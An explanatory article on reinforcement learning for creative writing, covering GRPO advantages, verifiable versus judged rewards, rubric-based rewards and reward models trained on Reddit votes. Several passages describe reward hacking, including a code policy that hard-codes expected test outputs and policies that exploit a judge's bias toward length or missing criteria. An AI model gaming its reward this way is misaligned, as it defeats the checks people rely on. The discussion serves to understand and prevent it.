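# Reinforcement learning for creative writing without a ground-truth verifier

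## Why a program can check mathematics and code but not a story

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a program or a person gives that output a numerical score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. With large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the method has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a short program can check whether an answer is right. No such program exists for creative writing, so researchers who want to train a model to write better stories have to get the reward from another source, and they disagree about which one to use.

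Training with a reliable check can greatly improve a model's accuracy. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek took a language model that had learned only to continue text and trained it on problems with known answers. They rewarded a correct final answer and a fixed layout, but did not score the reasoning itself. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students, the model's accuracy with one attempt per problem rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The same paper lists writing as a task for which such a reliable reward is hard to build.

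### One step of training

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over all possible next tokens, so the same prompt can give different responses. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, and each response it writes is called a rollout. In a training step, the policy writes several rollouts for one prompt and each receives a reward. The algorithm then shifts the policy's probabilities towards the rollouts with higher rewards and away from those with lower rewards.

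"Well" and "badly" need a point of comparison. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024 for mathematics, uses the other rollouts to the same prompt. If the rewards in the group are $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ in the original version is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean.

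Suppose four rollouts receive rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The mean is 0.6, so the advantages are +0.2, 0, 0 and −0.2 before normalization. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.14, turns ±0.2 into ±1.41. The policy becomes more likely to write something like the first response and less likely to write something like the fourth, while the middle two have no effect.

Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, which is tolerable for a mathematics answer. In a story, it means that the update treats a good opening and a weak ending alike, and the policy can learn which of the two earned the reward only over many rollouts. Two restraints keep the steps small. The algorithm clips the update once a response has become much more or less likely than it was when the policy generated it, and it usually subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy of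 itself. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, drop the penalty when the reward comes from fixed rules, because a rule for comparing answers stays accurate however far the policy moves. The penalty is still useful for stories, because most of their rewards come from a learned model, which is accurate mainly for text like its training data.

The division by the standard deviation is disputed. Before division, a second group with rewards 0.62, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.58 has advantages a tenth the size of those in the first example, but after division its highest and lowest are again ±1.41. Liu and colleagues object that this gives extra weight to questions the policy almost always or almost never gets right, because those groups have a small spread. Their variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It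 also removes a division by response length, which penalized long wrong answers less per token than short ones.

The case against the division is less clear-cut than the name "done right" suggests. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with right-or-wrong rewards, the update from a prompt is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards under GRPO, which divides by it, and to its square under Dr. GRPO, which does not. With one correct answer in eight, GRPO moves the policy about two-thirds as far as it would with an even split, other things equal, and Dr. GRPO moves it less than half as far. In their simulation, which used no language model and treated each of 6,000 prompts as a single adjustable probability of success, GRPO made progress on the hardest prompts and Dr. GRPO stalled on them. With stories, however,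 a score difference of 0.02 may be only scoring noise, and the division makes it count as much as a difference of 0.2. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained models on short fiction using the version without the division.

In both versions, if all four rollouts earn 0.6, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the prompt, whether the four were equally good or equally bad. Bay and Yearick call such groups silent. For a problem the policy solves with probability $p$, a group of $G$ rollouts is silent with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. At a 5% success rate with eight rollouts, about two in three groups are silent. Across the 215,608 problems of Big-Math, a collection with measured success rates, Bay and Yearick put the silent share at 44% for groups of eight.

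So a reward has to track quality on average and also distinguish between a policy's responses to the same prompt, which tend to resemble each other.

### What makes an answer checkable

A verifiable reward comes from a checker, a program that decides whether an answer is correct without relying on anyone's judgement. This works only if people agree on what a correct answer is, the test takes little compute (because training runs it on every rollout), and a wrong answer is unlikely to pass.

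The AI researcher Jason Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that some tasks take far more work to solve than to check. A sudoku takes many attempts to fill in, but checking the result takes only a glance down the rows and columns. NOTA6 (2026), in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, a Chinese-language summary of Wei's essay, lists the five properties he asks for: an objective truth, a check that takes seconds, the ability to check many candidates at once, low noise, and a graded reward that can rank answers. The first four are roughly the three conditions above. Mathematics often doesn't need the fifth, because marks of right and wrong are enough as long as a group of answers contains both. According to the summary, Wei also points out that preparation can make a task checkable. A competition problem becomes easy to check once someone has written down the answer, and a programming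 task once someone has written the tests.

For mathematics problems, Guo and colleagues had the model put its final answer in a fixed place, such as inside a box, so that a rule could compare it with the known answer. Mathematicians agree on the standard, and the comparison takes almost no computation. A model is also unlikely to pass by guessing when there are many possible answers. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess succeeds one time in a thousand, compared with half the time on a true-or-false question. However, the comparison doesn't check the reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of written grading criteria for language models, uses the term "spurious reasoning" for a correct answer at the end of a flawed argument. A program that checks only final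 answers would mark it correct.

For code, the checker runs the program on prepared inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. This still takes little compute, but the third condition is weaker than it looks. Suppose the task is to sort a list and the test suite contains three lists. A program that stores the three expected outputs and prints the matching one passes every test without sorting anything. A rollout that finds this shortcut earns the same reward as a real sorting program, and the update makes the shortcut more likely. So verifiable rewards can be gamed too. Engineers can make the test more accurate by adding inputs, keeping some tests hidden, or generating lists at random, because whether the program sorts is a matter of fact.

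Suppose the prompt asks for a first-person story of at most 600 words about a locksmith who has to open the house she grew up in. The story must include the word "brass". The policy writes four stories.

- Story A: her childhood key still turns the lock, and she bills the new owner the full rate anyway.
- Story B has the same turn, followed by a paragraph that explains what the house meant to her.
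- Story C walks through the rooms and lists a memory for each. Nothing happens.
- Story D uses "brass" in nearly every sentence and breaks off at word 598.

A program can count the words and look for "brass". It can probably also confirm the first person by counting pronouns. All four stories pass and each earns a reward of 1, so the group provides no training signal.

None of the three conditions holds for the rest of what makes a story good. The first is agreement between judges. Motwani and colleagues, citing earlier work on expert readers of creative writing, put it at a kappa of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is well above chance, so judgments of quality in fiction aren't arbitrary, but competent readers still disagree on many pairs of stories. The next obstacle is the time that judging takes. DeepSeek's model wrote 512 answers per training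 step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. A writing run can be far shorter, but 1,000 steps at the same rate would still produce about half a million stories, and at five minutes a story, one person would need about twenty years of full-time work to read them.

The last condition fails for stories, and it isn't clear that more effort would fix this. A bad story can have any property of a good story that a program can measure. A better test suite helps a programmer judge more accurately whether code is correct, but a longer list of measurable story features, such as dialogue, sentence length and rare words, gives the policy more to imitate.

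Programs can still check some parts of a writing task, and those parts are worth checking. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) probably take this as far as it can go in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*. They extract keywords that a response should contain from one or more model answers to the prompt, and they have a language model write small programs that test properties such as length and formatting. They report gains on tests of general instruction-following. They also suggest that the keywords implicitly capture tone, which seems doubtful for fiction because a comic story about the locksmith and a bleak one could share every keyword.

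### Scores from a judge

A judge is a language model that scores or compares responses, and it can at least estimate qualities that a program cannot measure. Papers often call it a verifier, which is confusing because its output is an estimate, not a result checked against an answer key as in mathematics.

The judge can use a rubric, a list of written criteria, sometimes with weights. Chen and colleagues ask that the criteria be explicit, organized, separable, and open to independent checking. They distinguish analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions of quality separately, from atomic ones, which reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question. For the locksmith prompt, a rubric might ask whether something changes in the story, whether the ending works without an explanation, whether the narrator sounds like a person who opens locks for a living, and whether the prose avoids stock phrases.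 The yes-or-no form can mislead here. Motwani and colleagues compare a criterion from medical advice, whether a response lists all side effects of a suggested treatment, with one from fiction, whether the story has a clear plot structure. Both are yes-or-no questions, but only the first has an answer that a pharmacist can look up in a reference book.

A reward model is another source of scores. Its builders collect many choices between two responses to the same prompt and train a model to predict which one people would prefer. Sometimes a language model makes these choices instead of people. For the general helpfulness part of DeepSeek-R1's training, Guo and colleagues built a reward model on 66,000 pairs, using another language model to judge each pair four times with the order of the responses shuffled.

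A score from any source can take one of two forms. An absolute reward is assigned to each response independently of the others. For example, a judge reads each locksmith story separately and might give 0.8 to A, 0.6 to B, 0.6 to C and 0.4 to D, the same rewards as in the earlier example. B and C tie, although most readers would probably see a difference between them. If the policy improves until the judge gives nearly every story 0.9, the group no longer provides a useful training signal, even though the stories still differ.

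A pairwise reward is the share of comparisons that a response wins against the others in its group. The judge sees two stories at a time and picks one. If it ranks the four consistently, A beats all three rivals, B beats two, C beats one and D none:

| Story | Comparisons won | Pairwise reward | Advantage (reward minus mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | 1 | +1/2 |
| B | 2 of 3 | 2/3 | +1/6 |
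| C | 1 of 3 | 1/3 | −1/6 |
| D | 0 of 3 | 0 | −1/2 |

The mean reward is 1/2 for any four stories. They make six pairs with one winner each, so each story wins an average of 1.5 of its three comparisons. Motwani and colleagues see this as an advantage because the judge only has to rank the stories and doesn't need a stable sense of what a score of 0.7 means, and because the policy cannot raise its average reward by finding a kind of text that the judge consistently overrates.

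The fixed mean also has drawbacks. Four dreadful stories get the same average reward as four excellent ones, so the training reward no longer shows whether the policy is improving, and somebody has to measure that separately. If the judge must always choose a winner, a group of four always produces a training signal, because six wins can't be divided equally among four stories. This is useful when the judge detects real differences, but when it detects none and picks at random, the signal pushes the policy in a random direction. The number of comparisons also grows with the square of the group size, from 6 pairs for four stories to 28 for eight.

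Pairwise comparison does not stop the policy from learning to win for reasons other than quality. If the judge favours longer stories or hopeful endings, stories with those features tend to win. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving what it was meant to measure, or while making it worse. It requires no intent, because the update favours whatever scored well. Guo and colleagues consider rewards from a model more prone to hacking than rewards from fixed rules, increasingly so as training goes on. In the second stage of DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning, they used the preference reward only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

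One warning sign is a fall in entropy, which measures how varied the policy's choice of next words is. Entropy is 1 bit when two next words are equally likely, and about 0.08 bits when one of the two has a 99% chance. When entropy drops too far, the rollouts for a prompt become nearly identical, which is dull for readers and gives the judge few differences to compare.

### Where the reward should come from

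Researchers have tried four ways to produce a reward for creative writing. Some write down criteria for good work, have a capable judge apply them, and use programs to check whatever programs can cover. Others train a judge on readers' choices, because they think people recognize a good story more reliably than they can say what makes it good. A third approach starts from human texts and rewards the policy for coming closer to them, or for writing what a judge cannot distinguish from them. In the fourth, the model compares its own stories using criteria someone has supplied, with no outside judge. This assumes that a model can often pick the better of two drafts even when it could not reliably write the better one on demand. Motwani and colleagues take this approach and combine it with a rubric that grows during training. A single training run can use more than one of these approaches.

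The judges used in place of a verifier differ in three ways. The first is how models in training exploit them, and how soon. Much of the evidence on this comes from medicine, science and mathematics, where experts or answer keys can expose an undeserved reward, and it is uncertain how well that evidence carries over to fiction. The second is whether changing the criteria during training keeps the model from settling into a trick or only replaces one trick with the next. The third is whether readers find the resulting stories better. Other language models have done much of the scoring so far, and they may share the tastes of the judges that supplied the rewards.

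## Rewarding a story for meeting written criteria

The most direct substitute for a verifier is a rubric, where the reward is the share of the rubric's points that a response earns. The main argument for this method is that somebody's idea of good writing is written down, so other people can read it and object.

Suppose the locksmith stories start closing with a paragraph of moral reflection during training. An editor with a rubric can go through the judge's verdicts item by item, find that a criterion such as "conveys an insight about memory" rewards those paragraphs, and reword it before the next run. A reward model trained on readers' choices returns only a number, so the editor would have to guess what raised it, collect new choices and retrain the model. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Rubrics as Rewards* that such reward models tend to overfit superficial features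 of the preferred responses, such as length and formatting.

Rubrics also require less human labeling. In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model for writing on 200,000 pairs of responses in which people had marked the better one. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had language models write rubrics for about 110,000 prompts, about 16% of which were writing tasks. This avoids collecting new labels, but the judge that applies the rubrics is usually a chatbot already trained on human preferences.

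### From verdicts to a reward

Gunjal and colleagues give each criterion $j$ a weight $w_j$. The judge decides whether the response meets the criterion ($c_j = 1$) or not ($c_j = 0$), and with $k$ criteria the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Dividing by the total weight keeps long and short rubrics on the same scale. A verifiable reward is the special case where the only criterion is that the answer matches the known one.

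Giving a fault a negative weight can push a story's score above 1. The locksmith prompt might have three criteria: something changes during the story (weight 3), the ending works without an explanation (weight 2), and the prose relies on stock phrases (a fault, weight −1). If the formula uses −1, the weights add up to 4, and a story that meets both positive criteria and avoids the fault scores 5/4. Gunjal and colleagues avoid this by wording faults positively, so the third criterion becomes "avoids stock phrases" and has a weight of +1. Story B has a change, spoils its ending with an explanation and avoids stock phrases, so it scores (3 + 0 + 1)/6 = 0.67. With stock phrases it would score 0.5.

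A judge might score the four stories like this:

| Story | Change (3) | Ending (2) | No stock phrases (1) | Reward | Advantage (reward minus mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 | +0.42 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | +0.08 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.08 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.17 | −0.42 |

Unlike the word count and the search for "brass", these three criteria distinguish between the stories. Story D still earns a sixth of the points for avoiding a fault that an empty page would also avoid.

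Fault criteria have a mixed record. In medicine, Gunjal and colleagues got the same score with and without them. Li and colleagues' medical model did better without them, scoring 66.2 against 63.2 on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. They attribute this to the judge's low accuracy on fault criteria. If the same holds for fiction, it is a real loss, because clichés are among the easier things to list.

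Gunjal and colleagues had language models write the rubrics for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, working from a reference answer to each. The models labelled every item essential, important, optional or a pitfall. For a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient, the reference answer recommended about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours, and recommending that dose became an essential criterion.

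Gunjal and colleagues turned these items into a reward in two ways. In explicit aggregation, the judge checks each criterion separately and a formula adds up the results, with essential items weighted 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole list and the response, then gives a single score from 1 to 10. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO and sixteen rollouts per prompt. On HealthBench, training with implicit aggregation led to scores up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training with a judge that saw no criteria. Implicit aggregation also did better overall than explicit aggregation, whose fixed weights can be brittle, according to Gunjal and colleagues. The exact weights may matter little. In a smaller experiment, removing the importance labels raised the score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%, while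 keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

The reference answers mattered more. Rubrics written from them led to a score of 35.9%, about the same as physicians' own rubrics (34.8%). Rubrics written without them led to 32.0%, barely above the 31.7% from a judge that had no rubric and graded each response against the reference answer. A story prompt has no reference answer in this sense. A model could derive criteria from an admired story about a locksmith, but they might penalize every good story with a different plot. Some researchers instead fit criteria to larger collections of expert writing.

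### Criteria for every prompt or for one

A general rubric applies the same list to every prompt, which makes it easy to write and inspect. Gunjal and colleagues found that a general rubric with items such as "response is concise" did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. They explain that a general list misses the requirements and typical mistakes of particular questions.

*RubricRAG* (2026) reports a similar result for criteria that people wrote for health and research questions. The more specific the rubric was to the question, the more reliably it favoured a good human-written response over a bad one. However, the bad responses came from a model guided by randomly chosen rubrics. They probably missed what the question required, a flaw that specific rubrics detect, so the test may overstate the advantage of specific rubrics.

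A rubric for fiction can be shared across prompts or written for each one, and both approaches have drawbacks. If every story has to contain a turning point and concrete imagery, the policy will learn to supply them whether or not they suit the prompt, and the stories will start to resemble each other. Prompt-specific rubrics can require a narrator who sounds like a tradeswoman for one prompt and the flat voice of a fable for another, but they give the people writing them more opportunities to mistake a personal preference for a requirement of the task.

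A specific rubric is not necessarily useful. In *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote a complete rubric for each writing request in a single call. A model trained on examples selected with these rubrics, and shown the rubrics as it wrote, scored 0.719 on WritingBench, a test of about 1,000 writing requests in six domains from finance to literature. The same model scored 0.725 when trained on examples without rubrics.

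### Mining criteria from a writing request

Zhao and colleagues got much better results by splitting the work into stages. The model (Qwen3-32B) first proposes 15 to 20 candidate dimensions of quality for the request, giving a reason for each and the evidence that would show it in the text. At least half must be specific to the request. It then merges overlapping candidates and keeps five to eight, because two criteria that measure the same thing would count it twice in the reward. Finally, it writes a scale for each dimension, describing five to eight levels worth two points each. For the quality of an argument, one level might describe relevant evidence that doesn't support the conclusion, and a higher one evidence that supports it without an explanation of how.

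The graded scales are less crude than yes-or-no items. The reward is the total points divided by the maximum, so a dimension with eight levels (16 points) counts for more than one with five (10 points), whether or not it is more important.

In both phases of training, the policy received the rubric along with the request. Qwen3-32B first wrote five responses to each of 15,000 prompts, and the policy learned to reproduce the highest-scoring one through supervised fine-tuning. The policy then wrote responses to about 4,000 more prompts, in groups of eight, and learned from Qwen3-32B's scores through reinforcement learning. A smaller model, RubricGen-4B, learned from the mined rubrics how to write criteria for new requests. Zhao and colleagues call their rubrics dynamic because they differ from prompt to prompt, but each one stays fixed during training, unlike rubrics that change with the policy.

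With mined rubrics, the 4-billion-parameter model's WritingBench score rose from 0.681 to 0.816 after supervised fine-tuning and to 0.863 after reinforcement learning. In Literature and Art, it rose from 0.64 to 0.84. On HelloBench, a test of long responses, the improvement was smaller, from 0.641 to 0.700.

Reinforcement learning accounts for only 0.047 of the 0.182 gain on WritingBench, and it also added 0.047 to the model with single-call rubrics. The rest of the gain came before reinforcement learning, from the choice of examples and from showing the criteria to the writing model. The criteria can also improve writing without any training. When DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a much larger model, revised its drafts up to four times using feedback based on RubricGen-4B's criteria, it scored 0.864, compared with 0.796 for its direct answers.

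WritingBench also scores each response against criteria written for its prompt. A model that has just read a list of likely criteria has an advantage over one that has read only the request. To find out how much the reward itself contributes, researchers would have to hide the rubric from the writing model and use it only for scoring.

Four experts also scored anonymized responses, using the same criteria, scale and aggregation as the language-model judges. Their average score rose from 0.546 for the original 4B model to 0.708 for the trained one. This is good evidence that the trained model meets the criteria, but weaker evidence that people would choose its texts if they weren't given criteria.

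### Criteria that separate good from excellent

Li and colleagues built RubricHub, a collection of rubrics, to avoid a ceiling effect in which good and excellent drafts both satisfy every item. For each prompt, they have several language models write criteria based on a sample response, then merge the lists. A model then compares two of the highest-scoring responses and adds stricter items that, ideally, only the better one satisfies. Writing prompts have more than 30 criteria on average. Across the whole collection, even a model as large and capable as Qwen3-235B earns only about 60% of the points.

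One of their published writing examples shows how "stricter" criteria can add requirements the client never set. The client, a social enterprise that helps employers hire people with criminal convictions, wants a course description with a list of activities and a list of outcomes. Most of the rubric's 24 criteria concern content and tone, but four of the last five require exactly seven activities, a particular bold label on each, a fixed order of labels, and exactly five outcomes. These four criteria carry 39 of the 197 points.

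The instructions for the hardening step probably encourage such items, because they require the model to avoid subjective terms such as "better flow" and to write yes-or-no checks that a judge can verify objectively. When two texts are both excellent, the difference that can be stated most precisely may well be their layout, which is seldom the reason one is better.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of hardening alone only in medicine, where it raised the HealthBench score from 65.0 to 66.2 and the score on a second medical test from 75.6 to 79.5. For writing, they report the effect of the whole procedure. They trained Qwen3-14B to imitate GPT-5.1 responses that had scored well on the rubrics, then applied reinforcement learning with the rubric as reward. The trained model scored 79.4 on WritingBench, compared with 63.6 for the version released by Qwen's developers. Its lead was much smaller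 on CreateWriting-V3, a creative-writing test, where it scored 70.4 to the released version's 64.6.

Reinforcement learning alone scored higher than imitation alone on WritingBench (76.3 to 72.3) but lower on the creative-writing test (62.9 to 66.9). Each method was run only once, so this reversal could be chance, but it is what one would expect if the rubrics described business and academic writing better than fiction.

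### Mixing judged quality with checkable constraints

Chen and colleagues describe rubric rewards as both a complement to verifiable rewards and a substitute for them. LongWriter-Zero and RLMR also combine two kinds of reward, scoring checkable requirements separately and using a reward model trained on people's choices to score quality.

Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write texts of several thousand words with three rewards:

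- The length reward depends on a range that another language model predicts for the request, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay. A text within the range earns 1, and one of 1,350 words earns 0.5.
- The writing reward comes from a model trained on human preferences. It covers fluency, coherence and helpfulness.
- The format reward checks for a planning section followed by the answer, and penalizes repetition, because the policy could otherwise reach the target length by writing the same paragraph several times.

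Wu and colleagues normalize each of the three rewards within its group, compute a separate advantage for each, and average the advantages. Adding the raw rewards would let the one with the largest numbers dominate.

LongWriter-Zero scored 8.69 out of 10 on WritingBench, the highest of the models compared. Its lowest score across the six domains was 8.4, in Literature and Art, where DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.6. Removing the extra pretraining on books, reports and papers lowered the overall score to 8.12, and removing the planning section as well lowered it to 8.04. These tests kept all three rewards, so it is unclear how much each one contributed. Three human annotators also preferred LongWriter-Zero to DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, with more ties than the automatic judge. The annotators compared responses to a wide range of user requests, so their preferences are little evidence about stories in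 particular.

Averaging has a weakness, which is that a draft can make up for a broken constraint with good prose. If its advantages are +0.9 for quality, −0.6 for length and 0 for format, the average is +0.1, and the policy becomes more likely to write at the wrong length. Liao and colleagues, at the Chinese company Tencent, designed RLMR to rule this out. A language model turns the prompt into a checklist of constraints, and a response passes only if it meets all of them. Each response that fails loses a penalty $\delta$ from its quality reward. The algorithm recalculates the penalty for every group, so that even the best-written violator ends up a margin $\gamma$ below the group's mean:

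$$\delta \geq \frac{n \, r^{\text{vio}}_{\max} + n\gamma - \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i}{n - k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses, $k$ the number that break a constraint, $r_i$ the quality rewards, and $r^{\text{vio}}_{\max}$ the highest quality reward among those $k$ responses. In Liao and colleagues' example, three responses earn quality rewards of 8, 8 and 3, the second breaks a constraint, and $\gamma$ is 1. The penalty is (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4. The rewards become 8, 4 and 3, with a mean of 5, so only the first response, which is both good and compliant, has a positive advantage.

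This can be harsh for fiction. Suppose the best locksmith story has 601 words against a limit of 600 and scores 9, while two dull ones within the limit score 5 and 4. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, the value Liao and colleagues generally use, the penalty is 5.25. This lowers the best story's score to 3.75, below the mean of 4.25, and the policy learns to write more like the dull story that scored 5. Liao and colleagues argue that a response which meets only some of its constraints is in practice a failure. That seems right for an advertising slogan with a word limit, but much less so for a short story that is one word over.

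Their ablations on Qwen2.5-32B show what each reward does. WriteEval, their own benchmark, measures the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to a reference response. Human experts picked each reference as the best of six strong models' attempts. ComplexBench and IFEval measure how well a model follows instructions.

| Reward | WritingBench | WriteEval | ComplexBench | IFEval |
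|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.14 | 3.93% | 74.78% | 83.36% |
| Quality only | 7.05 | 7.95% | 68.42% | 80.41% |
| Constraints only | 5.73 | 1.24% | 83.94% | 82.77% |
| Fixed average of both | 7.13 | 6.40% | 73.91% | 84.04% |
| RLMR without filtering | 7.34 | 9.31% | 77.83% | 87.14% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.56% | 79.04% | 86.65% |

Rewarding only quality made the model worse at following instructions, and its responses grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average. Rewarding only constraints made the writing worse. RLMR beat the fixed average on all four tests. Besides applying the penalty, it filters out groups in which all rewards are high, all are low, or every response breaks a constraint. On WritingBench, the penalty accounts for 0.21 points of RLMR's 0.80-point lead, and the filtering accounts for the other 0.59.

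In human comparisons on 200 prompts, RLMR won 45.5% of the time against the quality-only model and 33.5% against the fixed average. The 33.5% is a lead only if about a third or more of those comparisons were ties. Liao and colleagues report a win rate of 72.75% in their abstract but don't explain it in the body of the paper, so the lower figures are safer to rely on.

### Does literary quality divide into items?

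The main objection to rubric rewards is that the weighted formula assumes a criterion contributes the same amount whatever else the story contains, which is often false in fiction. Suppose the locksmith's last line admits that she sat on the stairs and cried. That may be the best line in the story if the previous 500 words are dry and restrained, but it is cloying if they are full of weeping. A criterion that rewards open emotion at the end would score the second story too high, and one that penalizes it would score the first too low. It would be better to ask whether the story earns its ending, but a judge can answer that only by weighing the story as a whole, and the rubric was supposed to break that overall judgement into separate criteria.

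Dividing quality into separate criteria can also produce agreement by changing what judges are asked. Li and colleagues compared human and model verdicts on 940 criteria and found a kappa of 0.74 for a 30-billion-parameter judge, higher than the figure of about 0.6 that Motwani and colleagues cite for expert readers of creative writing. But two people can agree that a text has exactly five outcomes and still disagree about whether it's good.

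For GRPO, the criteria need only put drafts for the same prompt in a useful order; they don't have to define literary quality. The three locksmith criteria ranked Story A first without any account of why its ending works. The judge can also use implicit aggregation, where it reads the criteria and scores the response as a whole instead of adding up the items. This lets it take into account what came before the last line. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results this way, even in medicine, which supports using written criteria but is some evidence against combining them in a weighted sum.

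Ranking drafts by written criteria works best early in training, when drafts differ in obvious ways. Later, most drafts meet most of the criteria, and the differences that matter are in qualities the list leaves out. A policy can also exploit missing criteria and the judge's errors, so the ranking may stop being useful as training continues.

Two experiments would help decide between these positions. The first needs no new training. Without seeing any criteria, expert readers would rank groups of stories that a policy wrote for the same prompt, some early in training and some late. Researchers would compare those rankings with the weighted sum and with single overall scores from a judge, given once with the criteria and once without. If the weighted sum agrees with readers about as well as readers agree with each other, even on the late stories, the objection matters little in practice. If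 only the single scores agree with readers, then a judge can recognize quality in fiction, but adding up scores for separate criteria doesn't measure it.

The other experiment would train the same model on fiction several times with the same prompts and judge, changing only the reward: a general rubric, a rubric for each prompt, or a score without criteria. The model being trained would never see the rubric, and readers would choose between the resulting stories blind. The closest existing comparison, by Gunjal and colleagues, is in medicine and science. WritingBench couldn't replace the readers because it scores texts against written criteria, as did the experts Zhao and colleagues recruited. Wu and colleagues and Liao and colleagues had people compare texts more freely, but the reward for quality in their models came from people's choices.

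## Rewards learned from readers' choices and human writing

Both of those experiments would rely on readers to judge whether a rubric works, so it may be simpler to learn the reward from readers directly. Some researchers learn it from people's choices between pairs of stories. Others start from texts by good writers and reward the policy when its writing shares features with those texts, or has the qualities that a model's own attempts lack.

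One reason to learn rewards from readers' choices and human writing is that stories are written for readers. The locksmith story succeeds if people who read fiction are glad to have read it, and a criterion such as "conveys an insight about memory" is useful only as far as it predicts that. When a language model writes the criteria, they may seem plausible but be badly wrong. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) at Meta had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 set up rubrics for sections of academic papers. Model-written sections scored higher on these rubrics than the published originals 100% of the time.

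People are also better at judging writing than at explaining their judgments, so a model trained on thousands of their choices might pick up some of what a list of criteria leaves out, including how a closing line depends on the 500 words before it. Those choices are probably consistent enough to learn from. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) cites the psychologist Teresa Amabile's 1982 finding that expert readers largely agree when they rank stories and poems.

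### From choices to a score

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model gives each story a score $r$, and the formula converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a reader prefers the first story:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

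Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, it reduces the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose the reward model scores Story A at 1.5 and Story B at 0.5. The loss is 0.31 if the reader chose A and 1.31 if the reader chose B. The magnitude of the gradient on the score difference is one minus the probability that the model gave to the reader's choice. This is 0.27 for A and 0.73 for B, so the less expected choice changes the model more.

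To build such a model, Fein and colleagues added a layer to a language model that turns its internal representation of a story into one number, then trained the whole network on pairs of stories. The resulting model scores each story on its own, but the scale has no zero point, so adding 10 to every score changes none of the predicted preference probabilities. This does no harm in GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean score from each story's score.

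Giving each story a single score causes more problems when readers have different tastes. Suppose a third of readers rank three stories A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of readers then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The best fit gives all three stories the same score, as it would if readers had chosen at random, even though each reader has a clear ranking.

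A generative reward model is a language model that gives its verdict as text. It usually reads two stories and names the better one. In the simplest version, it answers only A or B. In a fuller version, it writes out its reasons before it chooses. Writing a critique for every comparison takes more computation, but people can read the critique and see what the model was responding to.

### Learning from votes on Reddit

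Fein and colleagues took their pairs from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post prompts, others answer with stories, and readers vote for the ones they like. The forum has more than a million stories, so the researchers could be selective.

Vote counts depend partly on timing, because a story posted early has longer to collect votes and one posted late may go unread. Fein and colleagues therefore kept a pair of stories only if the one with more votes was posted later. They also dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs whose vote counts differed by less than 25%. The longer story had more votes in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they grouped the pairs by difference in length and discarded some until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training, all from before 2023, and 2,480 more recent pairs for testing.

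The filters helped more than extra data did. A small reward model trained without the timing rule levelled off at 65% agreement with the votes in the test set. One trained without the length balancing levelled off at 70% and strongly preferred the longer story in most pairs. Both training sets were at least nine times as large as the fully filtered one.

Among language models without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the voters most often, at 73%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 71% and GPT-4.1 at 70%. Two small open models stayed below 60%, where guessing gives 50%. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Among the trained models, the best Bradley-Terry model, with 8 billion parameters, reached 78%, and a generative model that answered with a single letter did about as well. Surprisingly, a third trained model, which learned to write explanations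 like GPT-4.1's before choosing, reached only 72%.

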